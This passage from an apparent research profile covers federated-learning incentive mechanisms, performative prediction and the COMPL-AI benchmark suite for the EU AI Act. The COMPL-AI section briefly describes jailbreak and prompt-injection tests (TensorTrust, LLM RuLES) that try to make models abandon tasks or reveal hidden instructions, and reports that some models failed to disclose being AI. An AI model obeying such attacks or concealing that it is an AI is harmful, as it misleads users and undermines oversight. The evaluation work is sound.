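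The data leakage that Konstantinov had helped to demonstrate in Zurich gives participants another reason not to train together. They can add noise to protect their data, but too much noise removes the benefit of joint training. In *Provable Mutual Benefits from Federated Learning in Privacy-Sensitive Domains*, Tsoy, Mihalkova and colleagues (2024) worked out when every participant can still gain. Two of the four authors, Anna Mihalkova of ETH and the high-school student Teodora Todorova, did most of their work on the paper as interns at INSAIT.

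In their model, each participant wants to minimise

(privacy loss)² + λ · (error)².

They measured privacy loss mainly with differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output. Adding more noise reduces privacy loss. A participant that trains alone loses no privacy but has a larger error.

For the task of estimating an average, the researchers found an exact condition. Give each participant *i* the number

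ζᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ²ρ²),

where ρ is the precision of an estimate from one participant's data alone and κ describes how much a message reveals at a given level of noise. Some choice of noise levels benefits everyone if and only if these numbers add up to more than 1. A participant that cares mainly about accuracy contributes almost 1 to the sum, and one that cares mainly about privacy contributes almost nothing.

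If λ is a quarter of κ²ρ² for everyone, each participant contributes 0.2, so at least six are needed for any gain. Compared with working alone, the best common noise level reduces the combined loss from privacy and error by less than 1% with six participants, 29% with 21, and 63% with 101.

Adapting noise levels to each participant's preferences can also help. In simulations with five participants and differential privacy, this always gave a more accurate shared estimate than equal noise for all, especially when participants cared little about accuracy. The researchers tried a second measure of privacy loss, based on how well others could reconstruct a participant's data. With that measure, adapted noise was better when participants cared little about accuracy, but equal noise was better when they cared a lot.

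Tsoy and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of preferences, collaboration benefits everyone once enough participants are available. This result depends on how one measures privacy. With the reconstruction measure, if participants cared too little about accuracy, collaboration was not worthwhile even with an unlimited number of them. The model also assumes that participants know their own λ, which a hospital or bank may find hard to state because its concern about privacy may really be a concern about losing patients or customers. The theory covers only simple learning tasks, and the experiments used artificial data.

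### When participants' data differ

In the honesty game, firms lied because they wanted to harm their competitors. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, showed that differences in participants' data can be enough to give them a reason to lie, even if they care only about their own accuracy. Dimitar Chakarov, who had earlier found a mistake in the code for the honesty paper, did part of this work while visiting INSAIT.

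They give an example with four participants who train a model with a single parameter, *x*. The best values of *x* for them are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the third participant's loss rises three times as steeply as the others' as *x* moves away from its best value. If everyone is honest, training ends at *x* = 1.25. The first participant wants a lower value, so it multiplies its updates by three. Training then ends at about 0.94. The first participant's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the third's rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

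The earlier payment rule charges participants for being far from the average, which is a problem when honest updates differ. Chakarov and colleagues based the payment on the size of the update instead. In each round, a participant pays

*C* · (squared size of its update − average squared size of the others' updates).

The payments always add up to zero, so the server makes neither a profit nor a loss. Tripling an update makes its squared size nine times as large, while the researchers assumed that a participant's reward can change only in proportion to the change in the model. Beyond a certain point, exaggeration therefore costs a participant more than it brings in.

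As a result, if the others are truthful, a participant's best strategy is close to the truth, and it gains little by departing from the truth. Keeping participants closer to the truth requires a larger *C*. If the differences between participants stay within fixed limits, the bound on each one's total payment shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* as more join. But honest participants whose updates are naturally large still pay more than others.

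The proof requires strongly convex losses and enforceable payments. It covers participants who exaggerate their updates or add noise, but not those who shrink their updates. In experiments with neural networks, the payments removed the incentive to exaggerate when the models were trained on handwritten characters or Shakespeare's text. Participants training on tweets had little to gain from exaggerating even without the payments. These tests had only three participants, one of them dishonest, so they provide limited evidence about larger groups.

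Later researchers have looked more at the cost of contributing. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) noted that earlier truthful mechanisms, including the one by Chakarov and colleagues, do not find the cheapest way for every participant to reach its accuracy target. In their model, each participant pays for every example it labels and wants to label as few as possible. Even the best equilibrium can cost arbitrarily many times more than cooperation.

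They proved that finding the cheapest division of the work is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, but an approximate division is easy to compute. If each participant is reimbursed for exactly what its examples cost, none gains by misreporting its data distribution. Reimbursing them this way requires knowing those costs and finding the money to cover them.

Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026) propose a method without payments in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*. In every round of training, participants adjust how much data they use according to their own costs and benefits, until nobody wants to change. If there are several such equilibria, a small correction that fades over time steers the group towards the one with the highest overall welfare. Participants must follow the adjustment rule and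 send honest updates, so the method does not replace the payments that Konstantinov and his co-authors designed to discourage manipulation.

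## What has he done on the social effects of AI and on the EU AI Act?

Konstantinov's group at INSAIT has studied how models affect the people they make predictions about. For example, if a newspaper forecasts that 60% of voters will say yes in a referendum, some undecided voters could join the side that looks likely to win, changing the result. The group used performative prediction, a mathematical framework for such cases that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. Konstantinov also contributed to COMPL-AI, which approaches the social effects of AI through law.

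### Forecasts that change the outcome

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error on existing data. In performative prediction, the aim is a low error on the data that appear after people have reacted to the model. The name for this error is performative risk:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(θ, *z*) over examples *z* from *D*(θ).

Here θ is the model, ℓ is its error on one example, and *D*(θ) is the distribution of the data once the model is in use. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for ways to minimise this risk. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev et al., 2025) studies how successfully minimising it affects the predictions and the population. Konstantinov is the last of the four authors, and Negin Rahimi of Sharif University worked on the paper as an intern at INSAIT.

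They chose a very simple case, a yes/no outcome such as whether a drug cures a patient. Let *b* be the cure rate without any forecast and *f* the published forecast. The actual cure rate then becomes

*q* = α*f* + (1 − α)*b*,

where α is the strength of the feedback. Feedback is positive here because of the placebo effect: patients who expect a drug to work do somewhat better. The forecaster's average squared error on individual patients is

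(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the error in the forecast rate. The second measures how unpredictable individual patients are, and it is largest when half of them recover. Any forecaster can reduce the first term, but only one with influence can also reduce the second, by pushing the cure rate away from 50%.

For a drug with a baseline cure rate of 60% and a feedback strength of 0.3, a forecast of 60% is exactly right and leaves the rate at 60%, with an average squared error of 0.24. The forecast that minimises performative risk is 67.5%, which raises the cure rate to 62.25% and lowers the error to about 0.238. The forecaster improves its score by less than 1% by publishing a figure more than five points too high. With a baseline above about 79%, the best forecast by this measure is 100%.

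Tsoy and colleagues pointed out that such exaggeration could make it harder to identify the most effective drug on the market, even though the stronger placebo effect is good for patients. For a drug that cures fewer than half of its patients, the forecast is too low and reduces the cure rate. With a baseline of 40%, the forecast is 32.5% and the cure rate falls to 37.75%.

Traffic forecasts have negative feedback, because drivers crowd onto the road that is forecast to be quiet. Minimising performative risk does less damage here than ignoring the feedback. Suppose road A would be the quieter of two roads 60% of the time, and the feedback is as strong as before. A forecast of 60% lowers the actual share to 54%. The forecast that minimises performative risk is about 54.4%, and it leads to an outcome of about 55.7%, which is closer both to the forecast and to the original 60%. But if feedback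 is strong and the forecaster updates faster than drivers can adapt, the best strategy over time is to alternate between extreme forecasts, which makes traffic swing from one road to the other.

All these results assume that the forecaster knows both the baseline and the strength of the feedback, so better information would not remove the distortion. If the forecaster has to estimate the baseline from a sample, the formula in the drug example multiplies any sampling error by 1.75, along with the estimated distance from 50%. In simulations with small samples, publishing the sample average sometimes gave a lower error than using the formula, but this advantage shrank as the samples grew.

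If the forecaster doesn't know how strong the feedback is, it has to experiment. In one simulation, the algorithm published forecasts of 0% or 100% at random for the first four rounds and estimated the feedback from the response. Its forecasts then quickly approached the values the theory predicts. With real patients, this would mean deliberately publishing false information for four rounds.

Repeated forecasts can increase the distortion. With a weaker feedback of 0.2, the best single forecast for the 60% drug is 63.3%. Suppose each new baseline lies halfway between the latest cure rate and the original 60%, and the forecaster gives each period's error 10% less weight than the previous period's. In the long run, the formulas give a forecast of 68.8% and a cure rate of 62.9%. A forecaster who repeats the last observed rate would stay at 60%.

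The paper was one of two from INSAIT in the main programme of ICML 2025. BNR (2025), the Bulgarian national radio, was apparently referring to it when it reported on a study of how models affect financial decisions, personnel processes and social networks. The paper contains no data from these areas, and its drug and traffic cases are illustrations. The researchers expect the results to carry over best where feedback is weak, because a straight line then approximates people's responses reasonably well.

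In a more technical paper, *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), Tsoy and Konstantinov study simplicity bias when no straight line or plane separates the classes.

### Fairness as a legal question

Konstantinov has said that mathematics alone cannot decide whether a model is fair. In *Finding the Fairness in AI*, a Communications of the ACM article that quotes him as a postdoctoral fellow in Zurich, he called this yes-or-no question "essentially juridical". Researchers can measure how differently a model treats two groups, and he suggested that such measures could help define requirements set by law or agreed good practice. He added that a model may be completely fair by one definition on a fixed dataset, but that long-term guarantees are an open problem. His comments there and in the ELLIS interview are about technical research and do not cover catastrophic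 risks from AI.

### From the AI Act to benchmarks

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, but much of it is too general to test directly. For example, it requires high-risk systems, such as those used in education or critical infrastructure, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In October 2024, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues released *COMPL-AI Framework* (revised February 2025), which proposes a technical interpretation of the Act for large language models. Konstantinov is one of the paper's twelve authors, but not one of the six marked as lead authors.

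The group started with six ethical principles from the Act's preamble. They collected the Act's duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, and translated these duties into 18 technical requirements, using properties that AI researchers already study. They then implemented 27 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Each benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1. The group took simple averages at every level because the Act does not rank its requirements.

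The table shows the requirements under each principle and the range of scores for the 12 models the group tested. An asterisk marks a requirement without its own benchmark.

| Principle | Technical requirements | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None for the model itself | – |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability; cyberattack resilience; corrigibility* | 0.40–0.83 |
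| Privacy and data governance | Training data suitability; no copyright infringement; user privacy | 0.99–1.00 |
| Transparency | Capabilities and limitations; interpretability; disclosure of AI; traceability; explainability\*; general description\*; summary of risks\*; summary of evaluations\* | 0.46–0.71 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias; absence of discrimination | 0.58–0.68 |
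| Social and environmental well-being | Environmental impact*; harmful content and toxicity | 0.96–0.99 |

Cyberattack resilience is one example of the method. The second principle calls for resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Article 15 requires this of high-risk systems, and Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The group tested models in isolation, so they narrowed the requirement to attacks that a user can type. These are jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety rules, and prompt injections, which try to replace its instructions.

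They chose two benchmarks. TensorTrust contains hand-written attacks that try to make a model abandon its task or reveal hidden instructions. LLM RuLES has 14 scenarios in which the user tries to make a model break a rule it must follow. The scores ranged from 0.27 for Mistral-7B to 0.80 for Claude 3 Opus. These tests leave out a lot, including data poisoning (the manipulation of training data), which Article 15 also names and which was the subject of much of Konstantinov's doctoral work.

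### What the 2024 tests found

The group tested nine open models, including versions of Llama 2 and 3, and three closed ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus). Developers have since replaced these models, so the results describe the models of 2024. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84. Smaller models were generally less robust, and all the models did well at avoiding toxic content. No model scored above 0.63 on the fairness requirement, which covers discrimination between people.

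Capable models did not always score well on other measures. Qwen1.5-72B scored 0.71 for capabilities but had the lowest fairness score, 0.37. To test whether models disclose that they are AI, the group wrote 74 scenarios with yes/no questions, some of them misleading. Llama 3-70B always denied being human, while Yi-34B did so in 36% of cases.

Some averages reflect the design of the tests more than the behaviour of the models. Every model scored 0 for traceability because none had a built-in watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-generated. Without this zero, GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score would have been 0.95 instead of 0.71. Every model scored 1 for user privacy, but only because the benchmark failed to detect any memorised personal data. The copyright test, which covered only passages from certain well-known books, also gave nearly perfect scores. Leaving out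 the whole privacy principle lowers GPT-4 Turbo's overall score from 0.84 to 0.80.

The group could not measure corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse a system's output) because the term has no clear technical definition. They found no adequate tools for explaining a language model's answers. They had a test for training data but could not run it without access to the data. For environmental impact, they provided a form on which developers report the hardware and energy used in training.

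Guldimann and colleagues warned that COMPL-AI is "not an official auditing software" and that its results should have no legal weight. But they concluded that none of the 12 models fully complied with the Act, and that nobody could build a high-risk system on them. This conclusion depends largely on missing public information about training, and the group acknowledged that developers might show better compliance with unpublished documents. It is therefore much less certain as a judgement of the models than as a criticism of what companies disclosed.

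At the launch, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed the project as "a first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements (INSAIT, 2024). Work was under way at the time on a Code of Practice for companies that develop general-purpose models, and the group hoped that its interpretation of the Act would be useful there.

### Later versions and criticism

By March 2026, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI had rebuilt *COMPL-AI* on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and were replacing benchmarks that had become too easy. They also planned to add tests for the Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security. In the documentation, they warn against comparing scores from the old and new versions, even on the same benchmark. The new list includes harder tests of mathematics and programming but none for privacy, copyright, watermarks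 or training data, so the original version's gaps in these areas have grown, at least for now.

Others have built on COMPL-AI. At the French bank BNP Paribas, engineers ran its tests from a command line, while the managers who approved AI systems saw only a summary. When one reviewer asked about a disclosure score of 0.50, someone had to search a 209-line log for the ten answers behind it. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that keeps COMPL-AI's requirements and lets reviewers open each score to see the tests and answers. It also measures the energy that each evaluation uses. In a study with ten participants, the average time to answer a question about the results fell from 56 seconds with the raw files to 30 with the dashboard. But everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, and most participants were researchers,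 not compliance staff.

Legality depends on how someone uses a model, a problem that a clearer display does not solve. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) compared 12 tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* and found that most were questionnaires that relied on users' own descriptions. COMPL-AI had the advantage of using test results, but it required technical skill and did not check whether a use was prohibited or high-risk. A model with excellent scores could therefore still be part of an illegal system for recognising employees' emotions at work. Tao and colleagues warned that the current tools may create a "false sense of compliance". Their comparison may overstate COMPL-AI's coverage of the Act, since they used its paper as a starting point for choosing which articles to examine.

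COMPL-AI also lacks a requirement for human oversight. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) proposed seven checks for it, such as confirming that a person can take control at any time. All seven examine organisation and design rather than the model's behaviour. This supports the COMPL-AI group's view that human oversight concerns the whole system, but it means that benchmarks can supply only part of the evidence.

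In *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026), Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues considered which tools could be used in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under official supervision. They called COMPL-AI the closest existing work in regulatory grounding, but objected that it has a fixed set of benchmarks and covers only language models. Their alternative lets users combine different tools, though they had tried only part of it in a real sandbox.

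There is also disagreement about whether compliance can be measured. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) reports the view that it may be impossible because researchers have no agreed benchmarks for concepts such as bias and interpretability. In *EADC* (2026), researchers try to make tests more rigorous by translating legal texts into formal logic and deriving a benchmark from the result. This makes it easier to check how a test follows from the law, but someone still has to decide what a word such as "appropriate" means.

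An amendment to the EU AI Act that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of those duties would otherwise have applied from August 2026.

Nadia Markova's doctoral project extends Konstantinov's interest in proofs toward regulation. Markova works on formal guarantees for machine learning and "provable security in the regulatory field", and is interested in combining logic and mathematics with models of human reasoning. A formal guarantee would be a proof that covers every attack of a specified kind, as long as its assumptions hold, whereas a benchmark such as TensorTrust shows how a model responds to a particular collection of attacks. Markova has not yet listed any publications from the project.
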